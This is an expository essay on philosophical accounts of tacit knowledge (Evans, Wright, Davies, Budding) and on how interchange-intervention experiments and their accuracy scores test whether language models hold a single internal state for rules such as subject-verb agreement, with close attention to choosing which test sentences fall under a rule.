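# Choosing test inputs for interchange interventions, and tacit knowledge of rules with unbounded domains

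## Tacit knowledge as a single cause, and the test that swaps internal states

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people act on but cannot put into words. The usual example is grammar. An English speaker who says "the keys to the cabinet are on the desk" makes the verb agree with "keys" and not with the nearer noun "cabinet", but most speakers could not state the rule they follow. Noam Chomsky proposed in the 1960s that speakers tacitly know the rules of their language. Researchers now ask whether the same is true of large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which also get agreement right although nobody programmed a rule for it into them.

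W. V. Quine objected to Chomsky in 1970 that any body of correct behaviour fits more than one set of rules. If speakers cannot say which rules they use, it is unclear what makes one set the right one. The philosopher Gareth Evans answered in 1981 that a speaker or a machine tacitly knows a rule if one internal state is part of the causal explanation of its responses to all the inputs in the rule's domain, meaning all the inputs the rule covers. In a neural network, experimenters can look for such a state directly by copying a piece of the network's internal activity from its run on one sentence into its run on another and checking whether the output changes as the rule predicts.

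### Evans's language of a hundred sentences

Evans imagined a language with ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). A sentence consists of one predicate and one name, so there are 100 sentences. The name a stands for John and b for Harry; F means bald and G means happy. Fa therefore means that John is bald, and Gb means that Harry is happy.

A theory of meaning for this language has to give the condition under which each sentence is true. The listiform theory does this with 100 axioms, one per sentence, such as "Fa is true if and only if John is bald" and "Fb is true if and only if Harry is bald". The structured theory has 20 axioms, one for each expression. The truth condition of Fa follows from two of them, the axiom that a stands for John and the axiom that F followed by a name is true if and only if the bearer of the name is bald. The philosopher Crispin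 Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, counts 21 because he writes the principle for joining a name to a predicate as a separate axiom instead of building it into the ten axioms for predicates.

Both theories give the same 100 truth conditions, so we can't find out which one a speaker knows by asking what the sentences mean.

Evans did not think that the speaker believes the axioms in the ordinary sense, because an ordinary belief can serve many different projects. Wright retells Evans's comparison with a rat that avoids a food which once made it sick. A person who believes the food is poisonous may avoid it too, but may also keep it from the family or take small daily doses to build up a tolerance, depending on what else they believe and want, whereas the rat only avoids it. Similarly, the supposed belief that a stands for John only helps the speaker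 work out the meanings of sentences containing a. Evans called such a state "inferentially insulated" from the speaker's other thoughts, in a passage that the blog essay *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) quotes at length.

So Evans treated tacit knowledge as a set of dispositions, one for each expression. In Wright's rendering, slightly simplified here, a speaker U tacitly knows that a stands for John if and only if U has a disposition of this kind:

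For every predicate Φ and every condition Ψ, if U tacitly knows that Φ is true of exactly the things that are Ψ, and U hears the sentence Φa, then U judges that the sentence is true if and only if John is Ψ.

The definition for predicates has the same shape, with the name as the open place. By itself this does not favour the structured theory, since someone who had learnt all 100 sentences by rote would make the same judgements. Evans's further step was to understand dispositions in a "full-blooded" sense: to ascribe one is to claim that an underlying state in the speaker causes the judgements. A speaker who tacitly knows the listiform theory then has 100 such states, each at work in a single sentence. A speaker who tacitly knows the structured theory has 20. Two of them help to cause the reaction to any given sentence, and each of them helps to cause the reactions to ten sentences. (The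 sums agree: 20 × 10 = 100 × 2.)

This difference has observable consequences. If an injury destroys one state, the speaker with 20 states loses all ten sentences that contain, for example, a, while the speaker with 100 states loses only one sentence. Learning differs as well. The ten sentences Fa, Gb, Hc and so on contain all twenty expressions. A learner who picks up the structured theory from these ten can understand the other 90 without having met them, and a learner by rote cannot. Evans held that a satisfactory account of the speaker's neurophysiology would be decisive. Wright thinks this gets the order wrong, because the patterns of learning and loss would determine which neurophysiological account we accepted.

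Wright also objected to the criterion itself. The definition for names mentions knowledge of predicates and the definition for predicates mentions knowledge of names, which looks circular. The criterion assigns no state to the principle for joining names and predicates, although a theory without that principle would derive nothing. Wright also questioned why facts about causes should favour a theory of meaning, since one could keep the list of 100 truth conditions and add, simply as a hypothesis about the brain, that a single state contributes to the understanding of every sentence containing the name a.

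This last objection matters little for testing the causal claim, because the amended list contains the hypothesis to be tested, whatever one calls it. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* concludes that tacit knowledge in this sense is not a form of knowledge, since it has no connection to reasons, justification or concepts. That conclusion also matters little for the test, because one can accept it and still ask how many states underlie the ten reactions.

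Wright suggests an alternative, which is to treat the speaker as a device that embodies a program. He sees no reason in advance why each axiom of the program should correspond to exactly one physical state. If he is right, a search that finds no single state for *a* would count against Evans's account of the speaker but not against the program.

### Davies's common factor

Martin Davies, who developed the account after Evans, stated the criterion in a form that applies well beyond names and predicates. The structured theory derives the truth conditions of Fa, Ga and Ha separately, but all three derivations use the axiom for a, which is their common factor. Davies required a matching common factor in the causes of the speaker's reactions, so a single state or mechanism must help produce the reactions to all three sentences. If a theory's derivations share an axiom but the speaker's corresponding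 reactions share no cause, the speaker does not tacitly know that theory.

Davies illustrated this with two machines that read aloud, Syst and List. Both pronounce the same 125 letter strings correctly, so nobody could tell them apart by listening. Syst has one mechanism for each rule that ties a letter to a sound, whereas List looks up each whole string in a table of 125 entries. If the strings have three letters with five choices for each place, then 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, and Syst needs 15 mechanisms, each of which works on 25 strings. Damage to the mechanism for an initial b therefore spoils 25 pronunciations, while damage to one entry in List spoils only one. By Davies's criterion, Syst tacitly knows the rule for b and List does not.

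Patterns of loss can mislead, however, as Davies himself showed. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* recounts his example of a speaker whose brain stores the 100 truth conditions separately, in a grid of ten rows by ten columns. The memory cells need two types of nutrient, one supplied by row and the other by column. If the supply to the row for *a* fails, the speaker loses all ten sentences containing *a*, just as a speaker with a single state for *a* would. The supply is a common cause of the ten reactions, but it has nothing to do with John.

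Davies's remedy was to look at revision as well as loss. Cutting off the nutrient removes ten sentences, but no adjustment of the nutrient will turn them into ten sentences about Harry. If a state instead stores what *a* stands for, changing its content from John to Harry changes the meaning of all ten sentences together. Revision may also bear on the one axiom that separates 20 from 21. A speaker with a separate joining principle could presumably change all 100 sentences by revising it once, while a speaker without one would need ten revisions. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* raises the doubt that somebody might devise a nutrient story for revision too, since Davies doesn't fully explain what it is for a state to carry information. That doubt seems fair, but revision is still the harder test to pass by accident, because it requires ten particular new reactions, while loss requires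 only that ten old ones disappear.

With human speakers, philosophers could do little more than imagine such revisions. A neural network lets an experimenter carry them out.

### One swap, step by step

A neural network processes a sentence by computing lists of numbers, called activations, layer by layer, until the last layer scores each possible next word. An experimenter can read all of these numbers and overwrite any of them during a run.

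Researchers need a hypothesis about how the network works to predict what overwriting an activation should do, and they state this hypothesis as a causal model. A causal model consists of variables and functions that determine each variable's value from the values of others. Intervening on a variable means setting its value by hand instead of using its function, then updating everything that depends on it. A very small model is enough for subject-verb agreement. Its input is the beginning of a sentence. Its one inner variable, NUMBER, is singular or plural according to the first noun of the subject. Its output is the verb "is" if NUMBER is singular and "are" if NUMBER is plural. Such a model is called the high-level model, in contrast to the network with its many thousands of activations.

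The high-level model implies nothing about any particular activation until someone proposes an alignment, which matches a variable of the model to a part of the network. That part is the variable's site. Suppose the proposed site for NUMBER consists of two activations in a middle layer, x₁ and x₂.

An interchange intervention needs two inputs. The base is the input the network is to process, here "The key on the table". The source is the input from which the experimenter copies a state, here "The dogs near the gate".

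1. The experimenter runs the network on the source and records the values at the site.
2. The experimenter runs the network on the base and, when the computation reaches the site, overwrites its values with the recorded ones. All other activations in that layer stay as the base made them.
3. The later layers compute the verb from this mixture.
4. The experimenter performs the same operation on the high-level model, giving it the base as input but setting NUMBER to the value it has on the source, and compares the two outputs.

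In an invented example, the later layers compute the score for "are" minus the score for "is" as 2x₁ + x₂ + c. The term c comes from the rest of the sentence and is −0.1 for the base and 0.2 for the source. If the result is negative, the network outputs "is".

| Run | Site (x₁, x₂) | "are" minus "is" | Network | High-level model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "The key on the table" | (−1.2, 0.3) | −2.2 | is | is |
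| Source: "The dogs near the gate" | (0.9, 0.4) | 2.4 | are | are |
| Base, with the site from the source | (0.9, 0.4) | 2.1 | are | are |

In the last row, the network's input still contains "key" and "table", but it outputs "are". The high-level model also outputs "are" when NUMBER is set to plural, so this swap counts as a success. If the experimenter had chosen two activations with no influence on the verb, the score would have stayed at −2.2, the network would have output "is", and the swap would have counted as a failure.

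The procedure has the form of Davies's revision. Nobody destroys the state for the number of the subject; the experimenter gives it another content and checks for the specific new response that this content should produce. A nutrient supply would not pass, since a value copied from one run to another would carry no information about singular and plural. A network built like List should fail as well, because whatever handles the sentence about the dogs would play no part in the sentence about the key. (Whether a swapped activation is the sort of state that Evans meant is a separate matter.)

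One success proves little, and experimenters therefore perform many swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = (swaps after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts) ÷ (swaps sampled)

If 184 of 200 swaps come out as predicted, the IIA is 0.92. This score is an average over whichever bases and sources the experimenter sampled.

The example assumed that two particular activations hold the number of the subject. Real networks usually spread one piece of information over many activations, each of which also contributes to other things. Distributed alignment search is a method for finding a site in such networks. It looks for a direction, or a small set of directions, in the space of all activations of a layer. For a single direction u of length 1, let h_b and h_s be the layer's activations on the base and on the source. The swap replaces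 h_b by h_b + ((h_s − h_b) · u) u, which gives the base the source's value along u and changes nothing at right angles to u. With h_b = (−1, 0), h_s = (2, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 2.6 and the new activations are (0.56, 2.08). Neither number occurs in either run, but the result has the source's value along u, 2.0, and the base's value at right angles to u, 0.8. The search starts from arbitrary directions and performs swaps on a set of training pairs. It adjusts the directions by gradient descent, the same step-by-step correction that trains networks, so that the outputs after the swaps come closer to what the high-level model predicts. The network's weights stay fixed. With several variables or several directions, the method learns a rotation of the whole space and assigns some of the rotated axes to each variable. The experimenter then measures the IIA on pairs that the search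 has not used.

### Budding's conditions for language models

The philosopher Céline Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, joins the two lines of work by applying Davies's account to language models. She places tacit knowledge of a rule between explicit knowledge of it and mere conformity to it. A system with explicit knowledge stores the rule and looks it up, as an old-fashioned expert system looks up a statement in its database. A system that merely conforms to a rule behaves as the rule prescribes, but the same behaviour can fit more than one rule. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform to both "pointy ears mean cat" and "slitted pupils mean cat". Testing it on a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would distinguish between these rules, but would not show what inside the network produces the answer.

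Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge, and Budding explains them with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". The first, semantic description, is that the inputs and outputs stand for something, as sentences and city names do. The second and main condition, causal systematicity, again requires a common factor. If several prompts all depend on the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, one mechanism must mediate all the answers. The third, slightly misleadingly called syntactic structure, concerns the physical form of inputs, not their grammar. All inputs of one semantic type must share some property that the network can detect and that sends them to the common mechanism. In the toy network, this could be one unit that is active whenever the prompt is about the Eiffel Tower.

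Davies thought that networks with distributed representations fail the third condition. Such a network represents "coffee" by one pattern of activation in "drinking coffee" and by a slightly different one in "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs share no identical property. Davies argued that without a shared property, nothing ensures that the inputs engage the same mechanism, so the network is not causally systematic. His view puts these networks in the same category as List.

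Budding keeps the first two conditions and weakens the third, requiring only that the network map inputs with similar meanings to nearby regions of its vector space. Her reason is that modern language models have an embedding layer, which turns words into vectors and gives similar vectors to words with similar meanings. She argues that this layer lets the network recognise inputs of one kind and process them alike, which is what Davies wanted an identical property to do. Like Davies, she does not require the common factor inside the network to have a meaning that we could state.

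The weaker condition still allows similar inputs to be processed differently. Nearness is a matter of degree, and two nearby vectors can still fall on different sides of a threshold in a later layer. Budding accepts that it is difficult to confirm that the pathways are identical, and relies on intervention experiments for indirect evidence that similar inputs are processed similarly. Weakening the condition is reasonable because it requires only what a network's design can provide, but those experiments now have to support both the second condition and the third.

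Budding draws on experiments by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who in 2022 looked for where a language model stores facts. They first corrupted the model's activations until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored them bit by bit to see which ones brought the answer back. This tracing pointed to certain middle layers. Next they altered the weights there so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and checked whether the new location also appeared in answers to paraphrased prompts and whether unrelated facts stayed the same. Both results were good but not perfect. She takes this as preliminary evidence of causal common factors, but cautions that Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits in other places work about as well as edits in the places tracing picks out. Tracing may therefore fail to show where the common factor is.

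An edit of this kind is also a revision in Davies's sense. It changes the network's weights to values the experimenters calculate for the purpose, whereas an interchange intervention keeps the weights the same and replaces an internal state with one from the network's run on another sentence.

Budding's doctoral thesis of November 2025, *What do language models know when they know language?*, gives interventions a larger role. It builds on James Woodward's theory of causal explanation to set criteria for when "surgical" interventions reveal a causal common factor. It then assesses two published methods and finds promising but preliminary evidence that at least one of them identifies tacit knowledge. *ChatGPT knows a lot, but does it have real knowledge?*, an interview in the Eindhoven university magazine Cursor, illustrates the reasoning with an example. If researchers change a model so that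 it places Paris in Italy, and it then places the Louvre and the Eiffel Tower there too, they have some reason to think that its answers about Paris have a common source.

### Finite examples and recursive rules

Evans's language has 100 sentences, and Syst and List read 125 strings. If Evans's speaker were a network, an experimenter could pair every sentence as a base with every other sentence as its source, which makes 100 × 99 = 9,900 swaps for each site. The strings give 125 × 124 = 15,500. A computer can easily run that many, and doing so tests every input in the domain.

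We cannot test every pair of base and source sentences in a natural language. The first question Wright lists for a theory of meaning is how speakers with finite abilities can understand a potential infinity of sentences. The usual answer involves recursive rules, whose output can serve as their input again. English lets a speaker extend "the key" to "the key on the table", and then to "the key on the table near the door", and the verb should agree with "key" however many phrases are added. The depth of a sentence is the number of times the speaker has applied the recursive step. With ten nouns and a single preposition, there are 10 subjects at depth 0, 100 at depth 1 and a million at depth 5, which makes about a trillion pairs of base and source. More computing power would help with those pairs, but there would always be deeper sentences left to test.

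One of Evans's two theories, the complete list, is no longer a serious rival to the structured theory here because, as Wright remarks, we do not understand what it would be to build a computer that held infinitely many independent items of information. Other rivals remain. For example, a network might have a single state that determines the verb correctly down to depth 5 but not in deeper sentences, and it would pass every swap between sentences of depth 5 or less. Tacit knowledge of the recursive rule requires one state behind the responses at every depth, but any set of test sentences only reaches some maximum depth.

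## Which inputs count as falling under a rule

Before experimenters can sample sentences to test a rule, they have to decide which sentences the rule covers. In English subject-verb agreement, the verb agrees with the head noun of its subject, which is the noun that the rest of the subject describes ("key" in "the key to the cabinets"). This rule seems to cover every sentence with a subject and a present-tense verb, but for some sentences it is unclear whether it applies. Even a sentence that fits the rule perfectly can give us no reason to prefer that rule to a rival rule.

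### Conforming, exemplifying and discriminating

An input conforms to a rule if its correct output fits the rule. The correct continuation of "The key" is "is", which fits both "agree with the head noun" and "agree with the nearest noun", because "key" is the only noun. Conforming is a weak relation, since even "The key must" conforms to both rules. Its correct continuation is "be", and the verb after "must" has the same form for every subject.

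An input exemplifies a rule if applying the rule to the input's structure determines the correct output. "The key must" exemplifies neither rule, while "The key" exemplifies the head-noun rule. The nearest-noun rule also picks out "is" after "The key", but it isn't what makes "is" correct. We know this because in "the key to the cabinets is", the verb agrees with the head noun rather than the nearest one. We can therefore check whether a sentence conforms to a rule by looking at that sentence alone, but to say which rule it exemplifies, we need a theory that also covers other sentences. The domain of the head-noun rule is the set of all inputs that exemplify it.

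An input discriminates between a rule and a named rival if the two require different outputs for it. Copying the number of the most recent noun often solves the agreement task, as *Exploring the Syntactic Abilities of RNNs with Multi-task Learning* (2017) points out, so a useful test includes sentences in which a noun of the opposite number stands between the subject and the verb. Researchers call such a noun an attractor. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018) adds sentences whose subject is not the first noun, and mentions another shortcut, which is to expect a plural verb whenever a sentence has several nouns. The rules compare as follows:

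| Beginning of the sentence | Head noun (correct) | Nearest noun | First noun | Plural after several nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The key" | is | is | is | is |
| "The key on the table" | is | is | is | are |
| "The key to the cabinets" | is | are | is | are |
| "The bankers think that the officer" | is | is | are | are |
| "The bankers think that the officer near the lawyers" | is | are | are | are |
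| "The car keys" | are | are | is | are |

Only the sentence about the officer near the lawyers separates the head-noun rule from all three rivals. "The car keys" exposes a flaw in the small causal model used earlier for the swap between the key and the dogs. That model sets NUMBER by the first noun of the subject, so it would give "is" for "the car keys". It is therefore another rival of the head-noun rule, and swaps between phrases like "the key on the table" and "the dogs near the gate" could never distinguish the two.

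People can fail to notice that a test set has no inputs that distinguish one rule from another. Budding recounts that in 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues found an image classifier that recognised horses by a watermark. Every horse picture in the training set carried the watermark, and the test pictures came from the same collection, so the rules "horse" and "watermark" gave the same answer on every picture.

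Some pairs of rules have no inputs that distinguish them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* quotes an example of Quine's in which pupils at two Danish schools learn English from different grammars that allow exactly the same infinite set of sentences. Both grammars fit what every pupil says, but each guides only half of the pupils, and nobody could tell from the pupils' sentences which grammar guides whom. The head-noun and nearest-noun rules are easier to tell apart because their outputs sometimes differ.

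Swaps can also fail to distinguish between hypotheses about what information a site carries. Suppose a site holds the grammatical number of the nearest noun. Copying its state from "The dogs" into "The key" changes "is" to "are", just as it would if the site held the head noun's number. Copying from "The dogs near the gate" into "The key on the table" does distinguish the two hypotheses. The verb changes to "are" if the site holds the head noun's number, but stays "is" if it holds the nearest noun's, because "gate" and "table" are both singular.

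### Sentences that are hard to place

The definition of exemplifying refers to an input's structure, and a string of letters can have more than one. A string can also contain the letters of a word without containing the word itself, as "The monkeys are asleep" does with the noun "key". Language models process tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation, so an experimenter cannot assume that a network groups its input into the same words as we do. Wright notes a similar difficulty with homing pigeons. Part of explaining how they find their way is discovering which cues they respond to, whereas theorists assume that speakers respond to the visible or audible structure of a sentence.

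Conversely, one string can be two expressions. "The sheep near the barn" can refer to one sheep or several, and the rule doesn't determine the verb unless the context makes the number clear. "Visiting relatives" takes "is" if it means the activity and "are" if it means the people. So a string exemplifies a rule only together with a parse (an analysis into phrases), and experimenters have to drop ambiguous strings or reword them, for example by changing "visiting relatives" to "visiting my relatives", which takes "is".

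Quotations can mislead in a different way. In "'The keys' is a phrase of two words", the subject is a quotation that names one phrase, so the verb is singular although the only noun before it is plural. The sentence still follows the head-noun rule if we treat the whole quotation as a singular noun. But the rule doesn't determine which verb comes next in "On the board the pupil wrote 'the keys", even though the quoted words include a subject that needs a verb. The next word is whatever the pupil wrote, so "is" is correct if the pupil wrote "is".

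Whether a sentence with a collective noun falls under the head-noun rule depends on the variety of English. American speakers mostly say "the committee is", so such a sentence exemplifies the rule in American English. It does not in British English, where speakers say both "the committee is" and "the committee are" and there is no single correct output. A language model has usually learnt from text in both varieties, so the experimenter has to choose one or leave collective nouns out.

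Centre-embedded sentences have one clause inside another, with material on both sides. "The key that the guard lost is rusty" is easy to follow, but hardly anybody can follow "The key that the guard that the dogs that the boy feeds chase lost is rusty", though it is grammatical by the ordinary rules for relative clauses. By the definition, this second sentence exemplifies the head-noun rule, because its head noun is "key" and its verb is "is", whether or not a listener can identify them. Anyone who wants to exclude it needs a reason other than the rule.

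### Four ways to fix the domain

The most direct way to decide which inputs fall under a rule is to use a grammar's structural description. *Under the Hood* (2018) does this for the rule that a present-tense verb must agree with the head of its syntactic subject, however many words stand between them. This includes centre-embedded sentences and nonsense such as "the idea under the puddles is angry", but excludes any string to which the grammar assigns no structure, even if people understand it easily. According to *Under the Hood*, a simpler criterion won't do because, without a syntactic analysis, it is unclear how to pair subjects with verbs over long stretches of text, where the nouns in between are also candidates.

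The drawback is that the domain depends on a theory of syntax. The philosopher Stephen Stich pointed out in *What Every Speaker Knows* that a grammar's rules imply that an expression is the subject of a sentence only together with a set of definitions. Two grammars that allow the same sentences can therefore give a rule different domains. In "there are two keys on the table", one grammar may treat "two keys" as a displaced subject that falls under the ordinary agreement rule, while another has a special rule for "there". A swap between this sentence and "the dogs bark" tests the agreement rule under the first analysis but no particular rule under the second.

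Many experimenters instead use surface templates, which are sentence frames with slots for words. The template in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) consists of "the", an adjective and a subject noun, then zero to three prepositional phrases that each contain an attractor, then a verb. The experimenters filled the slots from lists of 25 adjectives, 40 nouns, 88 attractors and 180 verb pairs, and sampled 2,800 sentence pairs, 700 for each number of attractors. The two sentences in a pair differ only in whether the verb is singular or plural. In a further test, they replaced the subject nouns with the invented forms "wug" and "wugs". If we take "wugs" to be a plural noun, the head-noun rule requires a plural verb after it, whereas a list of familiar nouns would not cover it.

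This template allows any combination of words that fits the slots, however odd, but excludes relative clauses, questions and sentences with more than three attractors. It also rules out fewer rival rules than it seems to. The subject is always the first noun, so no sentence can distinguish the head-noun rule from the first-noun rule. The attractors always have the opposite number to the subject, so the odd rule "after several nouns, use the opposite number to the last one" gives the right verb in all 2,100 pairs that have attractors. In the other 700 pairs, the subject is the only noun, so all these rules give the same verb.

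Better templates can fix some of this. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) places the distracting noun, or attractor, in a prepositional phrase or in either of two kinds of relative clause, and counts an item as passed only if the model gets both the singular and the plural version right. Random guessing then passes a quarter of the time, and a model that always prefers the singular fails. But the experimenter still needs some syntactic theory, because labeling one slot as the subject and another as the attractor takes a grammar, though perhaps a modest one that most linguists would accept.

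Speakers' judgements seem closer to the facts, because a language belongs to the people who speak it. Wright observes that philosophers who write theories of meaning rely on a rich set of intuitions that competent speakers share. If judgements fix the domain, it includes "the committee are" in Britain and excludes the sentence about the guard, the dogs and the boy. But it is hard to decide which responses count as judgements. In experiments reviewed in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023), speakers often produce "are" after "the key to the cabinets", and readers slow down less at a verb of the wrong number when there is an attractor. If everything speakers produce fixes the domain, "is" is no longer the only correct output after "the key to the cabinets", and the phrase no longer exemplifies the head-noun rule. If we set these responses aside as slips,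 we are already using the rule, or at least a theory that ranks careful judgements above quick ones.

That theory is plausible here. Zacharopoulos, Desbordes and Sablé-Meyer (2023), in *Assessing the influence of attractor-verb distance on grammatical agreement*, kept sentence length constant and varied the distance between attractor and verb. People made more mistakes when the attractor was closer to the verb, but mostly overcame its influence. It is less clear that careful judgement helps with deep centre-embedding, because speakers may have no stable opinion about such sentences.

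The last way is to let the system's own behaviour decide, so that the domain consists of the inputs it answers correctly. There is a sensible motive for this. Tacit knowledge explains responses, and where a network gives the wrong verb there is no correct response to explain. But behaviour lets in inputs that the network gets right by a shortcut, and it leaves out mostly those that discriminate. Language models do well when nothing stands between subject and verb and worse when there is an attractor, which, as *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) suggests, may mean that they use surface heuristics in place of a general rule. The two networks that Zacharopoulos and colleagues tested came close to chance when the attractor was near the verb. For such a network, a domain of correctly answered sentences would consist largely of sentences on which the head-noun and nearest-noun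 rules agree. (This selection also changes the score.)

Using behaviour to set the domain still requires the other methods, because we need a grammar or a panel of speakers to determine which answers are correct. If we dropped the requirement that answers be correct and let the domain follow whatever the network does, the network could never make a mistake.

A grammar is the best of the four ways to decide which inputs belong to the domain. Only a grammar applies to sentences nobody has yet written or judged, and a recursive rule has to cover those. Templates are a convenient way to sample from the domain, as long as nobody mistakes the template for the rule. Speakers' judgements are part of the evidence for the grammar and can help with disputed cases such as "committee". The network's behaviour should not affect which inputs belong, although experimenters may have good reasons to report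 separate scores for the inputs it answers correctly.

### The circularity objection

If an input counts as exemplifying a rule only when the proposed mechanism handles it, a perfect score is guaranteed. Suppose an experimenter claims that a site holds the number of the head noun, and 150 of 200 swaps come out as predicted. The experimenter can decide that the 50 failures were not genuine cases of the rule and report 150 out of 150. This would produce a perfect score even for a site that has no influence on the verb. Swaps at such a site leave the output unchanged, which is what the high-level model predicts whenever base and source have the same number, so the experimenter would keep those swaps and discard the others.

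Evans's criterion would then amount to the claim that one state helps to explain the responses that it helps to explain. The problem is easy to see in Davies's version. In a passage that Budding quotes, Davies calls a process "causally systematic, relative to that pattern", where the pattern is one that several input-output pairs share. If the pattern is simply "the pairs that this component mediates", every component makes its network systematic.

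The natural reply is that experimenters must fix the domain before they intervene, and on grounds that do not depend on the proposed mechanism. Both conditions are necessary. An experimenter could try out a site in pilot runs, publish the list of sentences on which the swaps succeed as the domain, and only then begin the official test. The result would be worthless, because the sentences were chosen for their success. Independent grounds alone are not enough either, because they can support several domains. There are good reasons both to include and to exclude each of collective nouns, quotations and sentences with "there", which gives eight defensible domains. Someone who computes all eight scores before choosing a domain will probably choose one with a flattering score.

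An experimenter can still learn from failures. If all 50 failed swaps involve relative clauses, the experimenter may propose that the network has a single state for the number of the head noun in sentences without relative clauses. This new domain can be described without mentioning the site, and the experimenter can test the proposal on fresh sentences. But success would then support only the narrower rule. An experimenter who excludes "committee" because British usage allows both singular and plural verbs must also exclude the sentences with "committee" on which the swap succeeded.

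Selecting inputs by the network's ordinary answers is a milder case. A network may give the right verb for both base and source and still fail the swap between them, so a perfect score is not guaranteed. But the selection is not fully independent of the mechanism under test, which helped produce those answers.

### Whether Evans's wording fixes the domain

In the passage that Wright quotes, Evans requires each state to be involved in the reactions to "10 sentences containing a common element". In his own small language, each name is a single letter, so this wording is enough for anyone to list the ten sentences that contain *a* without knowing anything about the speaker.

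Even there, the definition of knowing a name requires the speaker to judge a sentence correctly only if they also know its predicate. Wright grants that defining knowledge of names and predicates through each other matches how we ordinarily think of understanding a word, and that it would do no harm if Evans only wanted to characterise a concept we already have. But he objects that we are given no description of when the disposition will show itself that does not lead back to the same disposition. He compares this to defining a metal's ductility through further dispositions that we can only describe by mentioning ductility.

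The proviso could serve as an excuse. If a speaker misjudges *Ga*, a defender of the claim about *a* can say that the speaker does not know *G*, so *Ga* was not a fair test. In a language of 100 sentences, we can check this excuse by testing the speaker on the nine other sentences with *G* and the nine others with *a*. If the speaker gets all eighteen right, the failure on *Ga* counts against the claim.

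English agreement is harder because no single expression appears in every sentence the rule covers. "The key is rusty" and "the dogs bark" share only the word "the", and "Ann sings" doesn't contain it. Wright's formulation is broader than Evans's and includes sentences that "contain the expression, or exemplify the mode of construction". The three sentences share a mode of construction, but we need a grammar to recognise it because we have to know which word is the head of the subject.

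Wright's criticism of Evans bears on where this grammar should come from. Wright argues that if Evans is right about what a theory of meaning describes, theorists need data on how speakers learn and lose language before they can even guess at the right syntactic categories. He says that in practice they used no such data and more or less adopted the categories of the logician Gottlob Frege.

Both sources of categories have a drawback. Categories taken from Frege or a textbook are independent of the speaker's inner states, but may not match any division within the speaker. Categories based on learning and loss are more likely to fit the speaker, but they group sentences that the speaker gains and loses together, and Evans counted exactly those patterns as evidence for a single cause. Choosing the domain this way would therefore partly assume that it has a single cause. A test by revision could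 still fail, though, because sentences can be lost together without a single state for *a*, as Davies's nutrient example showed.

Experimenters who study neural networks have an advantage that Evans's theorist lacked. Linguists worked out the grammar of English from evidence about human speakers, most of it before these networks existed, so they could not have tailored it to a site in one of them. An experimenter can therefore use that grammar to pick out "all the sentences in which a present-tense verb has a subject" independently of the network. However, a low score becomes harder to interpret. The network may have no single state for agreement, or it may have one whose domain differs from the linguists', for instance because it handles "there are" separately. To find out, the experimenter has to describe the other domain without mentioning the site, and then test that description on new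 sentences.

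## The score as an average over chosen inputs

A grammar can determine which sentences fall under the head-noun rule, but an experimenter must decide how often each kind of sentence appears in the test. If a network passes some swaps and fails others, its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) depends on how many of each the experimenter samples.

### The formula

In general form, the score is

IIA = E[ 1{ N(b, z ← s) = H(b, V ← s) } ], where (b, s, z) ~ P

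- b is the base, s is the source, z is the site and V is the variable aligned with it.
- N(b, z ← s) is the network's output on b when z has the value it takes on s.
- H(b, V ← s) is the high-level model's output on b when V has the value it takes on s.
- 1{…} equals 1 if the two outputs are the same and 0 if they differ.
- P is the intervention distribution, the rule by which the experimenter samples b, s and z.
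- E is the expected value, which is the average of these ones and zeros when each combination of b, s and z counts in proportion to its probability under P.

The share of successes in a sample, such as 184 out of 200, estimates this number. N comes from the network and H from the hypothesis, but the experimenter chooses P.

A recent example comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which studies how Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" In one swap, the base asks for the month two months after April and the source for the month six months after October. The site is a set of eight directions in the activations at the last token. If these directions hold the starting month, swapping them should make the network answer December, two months after October. Nearly all such swaps succeeded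 just before a certain step in layer 18, and the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower just after it. The paper reports the sites before and after this step separately. If P picked one of them at random for each swap, the IIA would be about 0.6, which is far from the success rate at either site.

P also determines how bases and sources are paired. If it always pairs a base with itself, the intervention copies a state into the run it came from, which changes nothing. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that the IIA is then the ordinary accuracy of the network's outputs, so even Davies's lookup machine List would get a perfect score.

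### Average and worst case

Geiger and colleagues treat IIA as one of a large family of scores that measure how closely a high-level model approximates a network. To define such a score, an experimenter chooses a similarity measure that compares the two after a single intervention, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that turns all the comparisons into one number. For IIA, the similarity is 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise, and the statistic is the expected value.

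Another possible statistic is the maximum error. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) defines one version of approximate abstraction by the low-level intervention with the largest error. An addition example from Geiger and colleagues shows how far the average and maximum can differ. The low-level model adds two whole numbers. The high-level model can only add multiples of ten, so we round both numbers down before giving them to it. For 12 + 25, the exact sum is 37, which rounds down to 30, and the high-level model also gets 10 + 20 = 30. For 17 + 25, the exact sum is 42, which rounds down to 40, but the high-level model still gets 30. The error is 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, as they do in 45 of the 100 pairs of last digits. If all pairs are equally likely, the average error is 4.5 and the maximum is 10. If the inputs only include numbers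 ending in 0 to 4, the average and maximum are both zero.

Beckers and colleagues also define a version that uses an average, and their climate example shows why the average needs a distribution. A coarse climate model may have a single variable for wind, and many detailed wind maps correspond to each of its values. Someone who sets the variable must therefore specify how likely each map is. The same is true of NUMBER, because setting it to plural is one intervention in the high-level model, but the experimenter can carry it out in the network by copying a state from any sentence with a plural head noun.

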